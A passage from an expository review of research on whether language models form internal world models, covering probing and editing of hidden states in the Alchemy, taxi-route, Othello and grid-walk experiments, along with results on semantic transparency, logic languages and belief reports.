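For the edit, Li, Nye and Andreas took two texts with the same starting contents. The first text then described draining the first beaker, and the second described draining the second. BART and T5 process the whole passage before they write anything, so the hidden states at the opening description of a beaker can reflect what happens to it later. The researchers replaced the hidden states for the second beaker's description in the first text with those from the second text. The result should represent two empty beakers, which neither text describes.

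With the transplant, 75.4% of T5's next instructions were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%. These effects are substantial, but because a single instruction emptied each beaker, the hidden states might have encoded only that the beaker had been drained, without tracking its contents as they changed.

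In *Baked-in State Probing*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) tested BART using only its predictions. They built 100 Alchemy passages and had the model choose the most probable next instruction from 100 candidates. If the model tracked the beakers and used the result, it should choose an instruction that someone could carry out. It did so 48% of the time, compared with 45.6% for random choice. Toshniwal and colleagues concluded that the model either doesn't capture the world state or doesn't use it.

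They then added descriptions of the current beakers to the training targets. Depending on how they did this, the model chose a possible instruction 70% or 74% of the time, even though it received no descriptions during the test. With only 100 passages, the difference between the two means little, but both are far above 48%.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Li, Nye and Andreas used computer-generated instructions in their editing experiments, with models fine-tuned for those instructions, and checked only whether the models avoided using empty beakers. Toshniwal and colleagues' models had learned from human-written instructions. An encoded world state can affect a prediction without being accurate or influential enough to determine which of 100 sentences the model ranks highest. For BART, the probes recovered the complete state in only 7.6% of cases, so poor choices are unsurprising.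 Li, Nye and Andreas left open whether errors in the output come from errors in the encoded state.

Later work on larger models suggests that they may not keep a running world state for this kind of text. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama-13B passages about seven boxes. The passages included instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and ended with an unfinished sentence about one box. At the last token before the model's answer, linear probes could tell whether an object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy (chance was about 50%). Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30% on the objects that the passage mentioned (chance was about 12%). The model apparently gathered the information it needed when it reached the unfinished sentence, instead of updating all the boxes as it read.

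Tang and colleagues also found no sign that the model worked through the changes to that box one after another in successive layers. To handle removals, the model tagged the removed object, and the tag suppressed that object's name everywhere. This should cause mistakes when the same name also refers to something still in a box. They used the mechanism to predict several kinds of failure, confirmed them in the models' answers, and partly repaired them by cancelling the tag. The models they studied, up to Llama-3.1-70B in size, are well behind the best current ones.

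They suspect that the wording of the task explains why these models differ from small models that do track states in order. The text names every object in a box and every object that an instruction moves, so a model can do much of the task by looking up names and suppressing some of them. In Othello, a model can't look up the discs that a move flips, because the transcript never mentions them.

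## Judging a model's map from its behaviour and from its hidden states

Editing a hidden state and watching the next move tests one prediction at a time. A model that gives directions through a city must get dozens of turns right in a row, so an error that is rare on any single turn can still ruin the route. Vafa and colleagues therefore judged their taxi models by the full sequences of turns the models allow. Researchers later disagreed about the best of these models, because its routes imply a map of Manhattan that could not exist, while its hidden states contain an accurate one.

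### A high score without any knowledge of the board

A common behavioural test checks whether a model's top-ranked next move is legal, given the start of a game. The Othello models passed this test almost perfectly. Relying on it has some justification when the true world is a DFA. Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model's possible next tokens match the legal ones after every legal prefix, the model also gets every longer continuation right. But the proof requires an exact match, and a model can get nearly all next tokens right and still represent nothing about the world.

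Their example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. Two players take turns dropping discs until the board is full, and nobody wins by getting four in a row. The world state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal unless its column is full. A "model" that ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 is right more than 99% of the time. If every combination of column heights counts once, (1000/1001)⁷ of the boards, or 99.3%, have no full column, so any move the model makes on them is legal.

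A test of single moves can miss a difference between two states that a longer continuation would reveal. Suppose two boards differ only in the first column, which holds 990 discs on one and 980 on the other. Every column is open on both boards, so the same next moves are legal. Ten more discs in the first column are also legal on both, but the eleventh is legal only on the board that started with 980. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about automata from the late 1950s, guarantees that some distinguishing continuation exists for any two states of a DFA with no redundant states, though it may be long.

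### The compression and distinction tests

Let L(q) be the set of continuations that are legal from state q. The boundary B(q₁, q₂) is the set of continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂, and that would be legal from both without their last token. If q₁ is the 980-disc board above and q₂ is the other board, a continuation of eleven discs in the first column is in the boundary.

For the model, Lₘ(s) is the set of continuations that it allows after a prefix s, meaning that it gives every token in them a probability above a threshold ε. Vafa and colleagues set ε at 0.01 for their main results. The model's boundary Bₘ(s₁, s₂) contains the continuations that it allows after s₁ but not after s₂, each again cut off at the first token that distinguishes the two prefixes.

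The compression test uses two different prefixes that lead to the same state, such as two routes to one street corner with the same destination. The true boundary is empty, so the model's should be too. Checking every continuation is impossible, so the test samples 30 continuations after the first prefix, and the pair fails if any token in them does not also clear the threshold after the second.

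The distinction test uses prefixes that lead to different states, and it produces two scores:

recall = |B(q₁, q₂) ∩ (Lₘ(s₁) \ Lₘ(s₂))| / |B(q₁, q₂)|

precision = |Bₘ(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |Bₘ(s₁, s₂)|

The backslash means "but not in". Recall is the share of truly separating continuations that the model also allows after one prefix but not the other. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that truly separate the states.

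The Connect-4 model that ignores the board would pass every compression test because it treats all prefixes alike, but its recall is zero. A model that treated every prefix as a new situation would have the opposite problem, so both tests are needed.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In the taxi map, 9,846 streets connect the 4,580 intersections. Vafa and colleagues turned taxi rides into three kinds of training routes. The first was the shortest path between two points. For the second, they added random traffic delays to the streets before computing the shortest path, which gave several routes for the same trip. The third was random walks. The three corpora contained about 120 million, 1.7 billion and 4.7 billion tokens, respectively. The model trained on shortest paths had 89 million parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

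Judged by their routes, the models look excellent. For pairs of start and destination that were not in the training data, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible. The new tests gave a different picture (scores in percent):

| Training routes | Top next turn is legal | Probe reads the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
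|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100 | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

The random-walk model told different states apart almost perfectly, but half the time it failed to treat two routes to the same state alike.

These scores depend on the threshold. With ε at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the random-walk model scored 79% on compression and still had 97% recall, so it looks considerably better than in the table. At 0.000001, compression rose to 99% but recall fell to 11%. No threshold Vafa and colleagues tried made any of the models perfect, and the two shortest-path models stayed far behind on distinction precision at every threshold.

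They also tried to draw the map that each model's routes imply. An algorithm started with the true intersections and added real streets for as long as a route was valid. At an illegal turn, it added a made-up street, choosing the one that let the route continue validly for the most steps. For the random-walk model, the resulting map had streets with impossible directions, such as one labelled northwest that ran east, and flyovers that crossed other streets.

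A few random errors in otherwise correct routes might produce such a map. To check, the researchers took a set of valid routes and randomly changed one direction in some of them, altering as many routes as the model had got wrong. The map drawn from this set looked much more like Manhattan than the model's map did.

Finally, they forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Replacing 1% of turns at random cut the shortest-path model's valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut them to 8%. The random-walk model held up much better, completing 97% of routes with half its turns replaced and 74% with three-quarters replaced. When three-quarters were replaced with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, it completed 51%.

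### Random and championship Othello

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on two of the original Othello models, one trained on random legal games and the other on championship games. The older tests showed little difference between them. On compression, the random-game model scored 98% and the championship model scored 0%, so the championship model almost never treated two openings alike when they led to the same board. Distinction recall was 100% for the random-game model and 27% for the championship model.

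A detour test, which replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, confirmed the difference. The model trained on random games finished 97% of games without an illegal move, while the model trained on championship games finished 5%. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so a model trained on their games has seen little of what follows a bad one. The championship corpus was also much smaller, and this comparison can't separate the effect of its size from the effect of skilled play.

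They also gave seating puzzles to large language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but it passed only 21% of the compression tests, in which two sets of statements allowed the same seating arrangements. Although GPT-4 is long out of date, the result still shows that the tests don't need access to a model's internals or even its exact probabilities, since the researchers only asked the model whether a further statement was possible.

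### An accurate map inside the random-walk model

An illegal turn has at least two possible causes. The model's map may contain a street that doesn't exist, or the map may be correct but the model may have tracked the taxi's location incorrectly. The reconstruction doesn't distinguish these causes, because it represents every illegal turn as a street.

A model that loses track of the taxi's position would probably produce the worst-looking streets. Suppose the taxi is at one corner but the model continues as if it were at another, several blocks away. To keep the rest of the route valid, the algorithm has to draw a long street towards the second corner. A short street is enough to repair the artificially corrupted routes, because the turns after a changed label still follow the original path. So the control rules out isolated wrong labels as the explanation, but the model could still have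 a good map and lose track of where the taxi is on it.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's hidden states. For each intersection, they averaged the hidden states from many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections. The resulting list of 1,600 numbers serves as the intersection's code. To read the taxi's position, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current hidden state. At layer 18 of 48, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections, on rides not used in the averaging. A probe this simple can do little to compute the position itself.

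They then edited the encoded position by subtracting the code for the taxi's real intersection from the hidden state and adding the code for a different one. For example, if the destination was one street north of the real intersection and one street east of the other, the edit worked if the model now chose east. For 94.0% of the intersections they could test, the edit worked in more than half of the trials. In a smaller set of 200 trials, the model chose the new direction 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used the codes of random intersections and never when they left the hidden state alone.

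To test whether the map also included streets, Beckmann and colleagues trained one linear probe for each of the eight compass directions to predict the code of the intersection that a move in that direction would reach. The probes recovered 89.2% of the connections at intersections left out of the probes' training. The codes also reflect latitude and longitude, so the probes may have partly relied on a rule such as "shift a little to the north", which would often land on the right neighbour.

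In another test, which used no trained probe, the researchers inserted an intersection's code into otherwise averaged hidden states, gave the model a move and recorded which intersection's code grew the most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets. A high score is good evidence that the model has a map, but a low score is weaker evidence against one. In a smaller model, scores on this test fell later in training while the probes and the model's rides both improved.

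The model updates its position as it goes, whereas the language models in the box experiments seemed to gather the relevant information only when asked. On rides of about 30 moves, removing the position information from earlier hidden states cut the accuracy of the current position from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping just the six most recent positions brought it back to 91.7%.

Beckmann and colleagues also found a separate encoding of the direction to the destination, which they call a goal compass. Without it, more than 99% of the model's turns were still legal, but among rides to destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share that arrived fell from 94% to 23%. This model's ability to make legal turns is therefore partly separate from its ability to head toward the destination.

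### How a good map can lead to illegal turns

The errors arise partly because the model packs its map so tightly. It has codes for more than 4,500 intersections, and 244 dimensions hold 90% of the variation among those codes. That many codes can't all be at right angles to one another in so few dimensions. The average angle between a code and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees, so writing one intersection into the hidden state also partly activates others. This overlap, known as superposition, does no harm as long as the signal for the true intersection is clearly the strongest.

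That signal weakens on unusual routes. For the trips used to reconstruct the map, the shortest route was typically 32 moves, compared with 9 in the training data. A model trained on random walks also wanders, so on such trips it can be 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 from its destination. Such positions make up only 0.1% of those in ordinary rides and 5.4% of those in the longer trips, but they accounted for 57% of the rides that left the map. In these positions, the signal for the true intersection drops sharply and other codes add more noise. A wrong intersection can then become the most active, or several weakly active ones can together favour an illegal turn.

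Beckmann and colleagues tested this account by removing the noise from hidden states just before an illegal turn while keeping the true signal. The probability of illegal turns fell by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. They also produced illegal turns on healthy rides by weakening the signal and adding noise.

Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar codes, and 91% of intersections have a code closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. When the model confuses two similar codes, the next turn is therefore usually still legal, and the model can use the record of earlier positions to correct the mistake. This similarity helps less when the signal is very weak. In the largest class of failures, 29% of the total, the most active wrong intersection typically had no legal moves in common with the true one.

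This account also changes how to read the compression scores. In 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, the hidden states at the end of both routes encoded the correct intersection every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. When the researchers kept pairs of routes fixed and lengthened the continuations by moving the destination farther away, the score fell from 98% to 17%, although the intersection where they began was still readable in nearly every case. So the model usually encodes that the two routes have reached the same place and makes its errors later, in the continuations. Vafa and colleagues had already found a sign of this when the random-walk model scored 100% on compression with continuations of a single turn.

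Compression can also be misleadingly high. Very early in training, a smaller model scored 40% on compression even though fewer than 2% of its rides stayed on the map. It scored this high because it allowed the same wrong continuations after both routes.

### What the repair fixed

If a weak position signal causes the errors, strengthening it should help. Beckmann and colleagues added the code for the taxi's true intersection to the hidden state after every move and repeated the three tests (in percent):

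| Test | Unchanged model | With the position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal turn | 91.5 | 97.3 |
| Detour rides that reached the destination | 63.1 | 71.9 |
| Compression | 52.4 | 69.1 |

The repair eliminated about two-thirds of the rides with illegal turns, but only about a quarter of the failures under detours. More than one detour ride in four still failed, even though the researchers gave the model the taxi's position after every move. A better repair might do more, since this one added the same amount at a single layer regardless of how weak the signal was. But some failures have other causes. In 11% of a larger sample of detour rides, the model made no illegal turns but stopped in the wrong place.

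Beckmann and colleagues are right that the impossible map does not show what the random-walk model has stored. They inspected the codes, showed that the model acts on them, and identified a different cause for many of the errors. Vafa and colleagues are also right that the model's behaviour does not meet their definition of recovering an automaton, which covers every legal prefix, however rare. For someone following the model's routes, a wrong turn has the same effect whether the model has a bad map or loses its place on a good one.

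For the other two taxi models, the hidden states largely confirm the original verdict. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to all three (in percent):

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read reliably | 12.7 | 17.1 | 99.6 |
| Intersections where position edits usually work | 14.9 | 16.9 | 94.0 |
| Street connections recovered | 23.5 | 12.2 | 89.2 |
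| Detour rides that reached the destination | 0.0 | 0.2 | 63.1 |

Both models trained on shortest paths had a working goal compass, which helps explain how they could find good routes with poor maps. A trained linear probe could read the shortest-path model's position over 90% of the time, much more often than the averaging method. But edits along the probe's directions changed the next move less often than edits with the averaged codes, so the model may barely use much of what the probe detects.

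The amount of training doesn't explain the gap. The model trained on routes with traffic had fewer different routes in its corpus, but it processed about 8.4 billion tokens, counting repeats, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk model.

Longer training made later versions of the random-walk model more reliable. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) noticed that the original model was still improving after its single pass through the data, and they trained a smaller transformer for six passes. When three-quarters of its turns were replaced at random, the smaller model completed 85% of routes, compared with 74% for the original. The figure rose to 95% when they also trained the model to predict its own next hidden state from the current one and the next token, which encourages it to keep a compact summary of its situation.

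Beckmann and colleagues also examined these smaller models. Their maps were about as good as the original model's, but under the same difficult conditions, the smaller model with ordinary training got its position wrong on 0.56% of steps, compared with 1.52% for the original. Here the smaller model navigated better mostly because it used its map more reliably. The compression score hardly reflected this improvement, as both models scored 52% with the original test code.

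Another change to training, predicting several tokens at once, has had mixed effects. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that it raised compression on the taxi data, while Teoh and colleagues found that it helped with detours but not with compression.

### What a model assumes in a new task

All of these tests concern the task the model was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead tested how a trained model generalizes after being adapted to a new task with very little data. If a model has learned to represent Othello games as board positions, then after it is adapted on a few labelled examples, its predictions should depend on the board position.

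For the Othello test, they used 210 openings made up of the same ten moves in different orders, so that many different sequences reach the same board. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the model on 100 labelled sequences and recorded its labels for other sequences. Then they started again with new random labels, 100 times in all. For a board that is missing from the examples, no label is correct, so accuracy would be meaningless. They measured two other things:

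- respecting the state: P(same label | same board)
- distinguishing states: 1 − P(same label | different boards)

They rescaled both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

A transformer trained on 20 million games had a legal top move 99.9% of the time. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.70 for respecting the state and 0.62 for distinguishing states. An untrained transformer given the same fine-tuning scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to play had apparently not made the model more inclined to base its generalizations on the board.

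The model seemed to generalize partly according to which moves were legal. The second score was 0.63 for pairs of different boards with different legal moves, but 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves, so the model was more likely to give boards the same label when their legal moves matched. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model uses a coarser version of the board in new tasks, one that keeps what it needs to predict the next move.

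The taxi model groups intersections in the same way, but it also has a distinct code for almost every one. In a smaller taxi model that Beckmann and colleagues followed through training, the groups formed before the distinct codes. After 1% of the training, the researchers could read the exact set of legal moves from the codes for 98% of intersections, but they could reliably identify only 22% of the intersections themselves. By the end, they could identify 99.6%, and most of the grouping remained. A tendency to group states by their legal moves is therefore weak evidence that a model can't tell the states in a group apart.

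Other results in the same 2025 study suggest that the Othello model had learned something useful about boards. After fine-tuning to judge which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an untrained transformer. Predicting the random labels is a stranger task, because the positions of the discs don't predict them. A model could encode every disc and still represent two boards that differ by one disc as related.

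In the study's best-known result, a transformer predicted the orbits in simulated solar systems almost perfectly, but when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces, its answers fitted a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of this failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, which made neighbouring positions as unrelated at the start of training as distant ones. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training sequences to make the predictions stable. With a long context, their transformer fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. When they limited it to the most recent positions, it learned to represent Newton's forces.

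## Which properties of the language and the text make meaning learnable

What a model learns about meaning depends on properties of the language and of the model's text, just as what the transformers learned about orbits depended on their data. One such property is whether an expression's meaning changes with the words around it.

### Expressions that keep their meaning

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) call a language strongly transparent if every expression has the same denotation wherever it can occur. In sums, for example, `2+6` has the value 8 whether it stands alone or occurs inside `2+6+4`. Python doesn't meet this condition, because the value of a variable can change. In `x = 2; x + 6`, the expression `x` denotes 2, but after `x = 5` it denotes 5, so a reader has to look at the surrounding text to find its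 value, much as with an English pronoun.

Merrill and colleagues asked whether unit tests, a case Bender and Koller had partly conceded, could in principle teach a learner a language's semantics. They replaced the tests with an idealized source of information, an assertion oracle. The learner gives the oracle two expressions, e and e′, and a context κ, the text to their left and right. The oracle returns 1 if e and e′ have the same denotation in κ, and 0 otherwise. It stands in for `assert` statements in code, which programmers write because they expect them to hold.

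After finitely many queries, the learner must store a representation of each expression. A second procedure takes two stored representations and a context and, without further queries, decides whether the expressions are equal in that context. The learner succeeds only if this decision is right for every pair of expressions in every context.

Merrill and colleagues prove that a simple method works for strongly transparent languages. To represent an expression e, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals e, and stores the position of the first that does. The search always ends because it eventually reaches e itself. If `8` is the first string equal to `2+6`, it is also the first string equal to `5+3`, so both expressions get the same number. Expressions with different values get different numbers. Since context never changes an expression's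 value in these languages, comparing the numbers correctly shows whether two expressions are equal in any context.

Their counterexample is a family of languages based on Python. Each program defines a function `leq()` that checks whether a number n, written in the program, is less than M. M is fixed within a language, can be infinite, and never appears in the text. The learner has to decide when `leq()` equals `True`.

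Suppose M is infinite and the learner tries n = 3, 10 and 500. The oracle returns 1 each time, as it would if M were 501, so the learner stores the same representations for both languages. But at n = 501, `leq()` is true in one language and false in the other, so the learner must be wrong about one of them. More queries only move the first mistake to a larger number. Learning becomes uncomputable in the sense that no algorithm can learn the whole family.

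The result depends on requiring the learner to make no mistakes, even on programs with numbers too long to print. If n had an upper limit, a binary search would find everything the learner needs to know about M in a number of queries proportional to the number of digits in that limit. Ruling out an infinite M would also make this example learnable, because the learner could count upwards until the answer changed. But Merrill and colleagues mention a variant in which M is a finite list and the function checks whether n is on it, so the learner can never be sure that it has found the last number.

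In another respect the setting makes learning too easy, because the learner can get an answer to any query, which no corpus can provide. The proofs are therefore little help in predicting which languages a transformer will learn from a finite text. They also leave out anything in the world that affects meaning without appearing in the text. Merrill and colleagues expect such influences to make natural language harder to learn, but they do not prove it.

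Whether a language is transparent also depends on what we take its expressions to denote. In the robot language, `move` always denotes the same function from one world state to the next, so the language is transparent. If `move` denoted the resulting world state instead, its denotation would depend on the commands before it. We could also make `x` transparent by letting it denote a function from variable settings to values, but a single assertion would then check that function at only one setting. Jin and Rinard's grid pairs have the same limitation, since each pair shows what a program does from only one starting world.

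### A logic language and its context-dependent copy

*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) tests whether transparency matters for real neural networks. The paper's first language consists of fully bracketed logical formulas built from T (true), F (false), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ¬ (not). For example, `((¬T) ∨ T)` is true because its right half is true.

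They then made a copy with the same grammar, in which `(¬T)` also turns every T in the expression joined to it into F, and `(¬F)` likewise turns every F into T. In the copy, `((¬T) ∨ T)` is false, because the T on the right now means F. The meaning of a T or F therefore depends on the rest of the formula.

The training text for each language contained about 819 million statements of the form a=b, where a and b are formulas with the same truth value, such as `(T∧F)=(F∨F)`. T and F never stood alone on either side, so the text never gave a formula's truth value directly. Wu and colleagues trained two kinds of transformer from scratch, each with about 87 million parameters. One used the GPT-2 design and predicted the next token. The other was a masked language model that used the RoBERTa design and predicted hidden tokens from the text on both sides.

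In the first test, a probe received the hidden states for two new formulas, processed separately, and had to decide whether their truth values matched. A simple version of the probe used one list of numbers per formula, while a stronger version learned which tokens to weight most. In the second test, the model had to complete a statement such as a=(T∧_) with T or F, without a probe. The correct token is the truth value of a. Chance accuracy is 50% in both tests.

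| Model | Language | Simple probe | Stronger probe | No probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | Transparent | 98.8 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| Next-token | Context-dependent | 79.9 | 82.5 | 91.1 |
| Masked | Transparent | 50.1 | 63.8 | 95.4 |
| Masked | Context-dependent | 49.5 | 49.7 | 50.4 |

Both models did worse on the context-dependent copy, and neither test detected that the masked model had learned anything. Some of the averages combine very different results. One of the five training runs for the next-token model's stronger probe ended near 50% on the copy, so the other four must have averaged about 90%. Untrained networks scored about 50% everywhere, so the probes had not learned the logic on their own.

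Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of transparency. However, the copy also requires more computation, because the model has to compute whether a `(¬T)` elsewhere in the formula affects each T. A transparent language with equally intricate rules might be just as hard to learn. The experiment shows that this kind of context dependence makes a language harder to learn, but not that transparency separates easy languages from hard ones.

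The masked model's results on the transparent language are also a reason to interpret probes cautiously. The simple probe found nothing, yet the model completed 95.4% of the statements correctly. The model may work out a formula's truth value only when it needs that value to fill a blank elsewhere in the statement, much as the models in the box experiments seemed to gather information when they reached the unfinished sentence. Adding layers to the stronger probe raised its score from 63.8% to 83.4%, so some of the information was present but hard to extract.

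### Trivial statements in the training text

Wu and colleagues got the high scores only after they had added some seemingly useless statements to the text. These are the simple probe's scores for the next-token model on the transparent language:

| Statements in the training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| a=b | 50.5 |
| a=b and b=a | 50.3 |
| a=b, a=a and b=b | 92.7 |
| All four | 98.8 |

The language was the same in all four cases and every statement was true, but without statements like a=a, the probe could get nothing useful from the model's hidden states. One possible reason is that the truth value of a provides at most one bit of information about b, which is about 49 tokens long on average, so a model that ignores truth values predicts almost as well as one that computes them. It is less clear why statements like a=a help so much, but Wu and colleagues suggest that they make the meaning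 of the equals sign easier to learn.

If Wu and colleagues are right, a corpus can contain only true statements and still be a poor source of meaning. An ordinary English text that contains "Corgis are the cutest dogs" may not contain "Corgis are Corgis". They did not test whether a small share of statements like the second would be enough.

### Names inside belief reports

English is not strongly transparent. In a standard example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem*, Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but does not know that he is her coworker Clark Kent. It seems wrong to conclude that she believes Clark Kent can fly, even though both names refer to the same man. Philosophers call a context like "Lois Lane believes that ... can fly" referentially opaque, because replacing a name with another name for the same thing can change whether the sentence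 is true.

Wu and colleagues prove that a language with such contexts cannot be strongly transparent if the meaning of a whole expression depends only on the meanings of its parts. If each name contributed the same meaning in every context, replacing a name with another that has the same meaning could never change the meaning of the whole expression.

Wu and colleagues then tested GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and BERT-large (340 million) on pairs of sentences that differed in one phrase. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" can differ in truth, because she may not know that Gagarin went to space. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are either both true or both false. To make sure that the models associated the two phrases in each pair, the researchers kept only facts that the models could complete correctly.

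A probe sorted these pairs with 100% accuracy, but it could do so just by recognizing verbs like "wants". To block this shortcut, Wu and colleagues joined one clause of each kind into a single sentence, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed the phrase in only one of the clauses. The probe then had to identify which verb governed the changed phrase. Its accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT, and it classified most pairs as equivalent. When Wu and colleagues trained the whole model on the task, it stayed at chance with up to 10,000 examples but reached almost 100% with enough training data, possibly by using another shortcut.

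Wu and colleagues conclude that the models do not represent opacity adequately. I think the evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because the same type of probe had failed to detect the masked model's ability to evaluate formulas, and the English experiment had no equivalent of the test without a probe. They also compared the two sentences' hidden states directly and found no reliable difference between opaque and transparent verbs, but overall similarity is a crude measure of whether two sentences must have the same truth value.

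The labels are also simpler than English. Zhang and Davidson, in *Interpreting referential noun phrases in belief reports*, discuss the sentence "Julie believes Elizabeth's poem will win the competition". On the de dicto reading, Julie herself thinks of the poem as Elizabeth's. On the de re reading, the speaker describes it that way, and Julie may not know who wrote it. The speaker could then use another description of the same poem without making the sentence false. Wu and colleagues' labels allow only the de dicto reading.

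GPT-2 and BERT are long out of date, but there is little evidence about substitution in later models. *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 both accepted "Madrid" in place of "the capital of Spain" in a sentence about Maria's thoughts, producing the absurd "Maria thinks that Madrid was not always Madrid". This is a single hand-picked example, and much stronger models have since replaced both systems.

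A larger test of a related ability suggests that models can still have difficulty with belief reports. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), ten models read statements such as "I believe that X" and had to say whether the user believes X. The correct answer does not depend on whether X is true. Yet average accuracy differed between true and false claims, from 50 points higher on true claims with some verbs to 14 points lower with others. The truth of a claim therefore affected how the models interpreted a report of belief, although the test does not show how they would handle two names for the same thing.

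Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026), in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, used a small generated world to separate what a phrase refers to from how its parts determine the referent. A prompt described how six people were related and then gave a phrase such as "Amber's parent's friend". The correct answer was the person in one task and the formula friend(parent(amber)) in the other.

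Five models, including GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, got the formula right 95.0% of the time and the person 79.8%. Human participants did better on the person (82.8%) than on the formula (71.1%), though they saw only the shortest phrases. A model can write the formula by rearranging the words of the phrase, but to identify the person it has to use the relationships in the rest of the prompt. When Evelo and colleagues replaced the names and relations with arbitrary symbols, the models' accuracy on the person was only 66.1%. These models are no longer among the most capable, but the result is consistent with the logic experiment, where meanings that depended on context were harder.

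### Exploring or heading for a goal

Two corpora that describe the same world in the same language can differ in what a model can learn from them about that world. If a driver always takes the shortest route, a record of the trips rarely shows two ways of reaching the same corner. The taxi and Othello models trained on random moves tracked their worlds better than those trained on purposeful moves.

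Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, compared the computations that the two kinds of text produce. Their world is a 4 by 4 grid whose squares have two-letter names. A walk looks like `ab EAST cd SOUTH ef`. The names change with every training sequence, so a model has to work out each grid from the walk it has just read. They trained three transformers with 124 million parameters:

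- The exploration model read random walks of 120 steps and learned to predict each next direction and square.
- The shortest-path model read a walk that visited all 16 squares exactly once, followed by a start and a goal. It learned to write a shortest path between them.
- The mixed model began as a copy of the shortest-path model. Further training taught it to write shortest paths after reading random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

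The exploration model predicted a valid next step 98.3% of the time on 5 by 5 grids, larger than any in its training data. The shortest-path model was perfect on its own task but solved only 3.6% of problems that required a path from one edge of a 5 by 5 grid to the opposite edge. When the initial walk had a different length from those in training, it solved none. The mixed model stayed above 97% for walks of 10 to 50 steps and solved 42.2% of problems on 5 by 5 grids. These scores are not a fair ranking of the models, because writing a whole shortest path is harder than predicting one valid step.

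The exploration model seems to use a shortcut early in a walk and replace it later. After two or three steps, it was always right and strongly favoured going back the way it had come, which is always legal. Accuracy fell to 71% at around 11 steps, then rose above 96% after 30 as the preference for turning back disappeared. By then the walk had usually covered enough of the grid for a map to be useful.

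Its hidden states support this interpretation. By the eighth of its twelve layers, a linear probe for a square's coordinates explained 93% of their variation, and the directions for the two coordinates were almost at right angles. In the shortest-path model, by contrast, squares that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid had nearly identical hidden states.

Baumgartner and colleagues set the hidden states at all earlier direction words to zero before a chosen layer. The exploration model then had to complete a loop, for example by naming the square it reaches after one step north, one west, one south and one east. On loops of 4 to 12 steps, it failed almost completely when they did this in the early layers but was 100% correct when they did it at layer 8 or later. By that point, the other hidden states contained everything needed to complete the loop. The two models that wrote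 shortest paths recovered only gradually when the intervention came at later layers, and they relied on the direction words through all the layers.

Besides purpose, the models differed in what they learned to predict. The exploration model learned to predict every step of the walks, while the other two learned to predict only the path at the end. The mixed model read random walks without learning to predict them, and it kept its predecessor's dependence on direction words. Perhaps a model has to predict exploratory moves, not just read them, to develop a self-sufficient map, or perhaps the earlier training was hard to undo. The taxi comparison is cleaner because all three of its models learned to predict whole routes.

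### A walker that must reach home

In the last layers of the exploration model, squares with the same available moves had similar hidden states. The corners, for example, formed separate groups according to which two directions were open. The squares' coordinates were clearest a few layers earlier. Testing whether the geometry inside a model mirrors the world, or only what the model needs for its predictions, requires a world in which we can calculate exactly what information the predictions require.

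*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* uses random walks on a lattice that must reach a fixed endpoint after exactly 20 steps. Every such route is equally likely. Suppose the endpoint is the starting square, and the walker is two squares east of it with four steps left. There are 16 routes back. Nine begin with a step west, three north, three south and one east, so the next step is west with probability 9/16.

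The walker's position and the number of steps left are a sufficient statistic, which means that no other information about the past, such as the route the walker took, improves predictions of the future.

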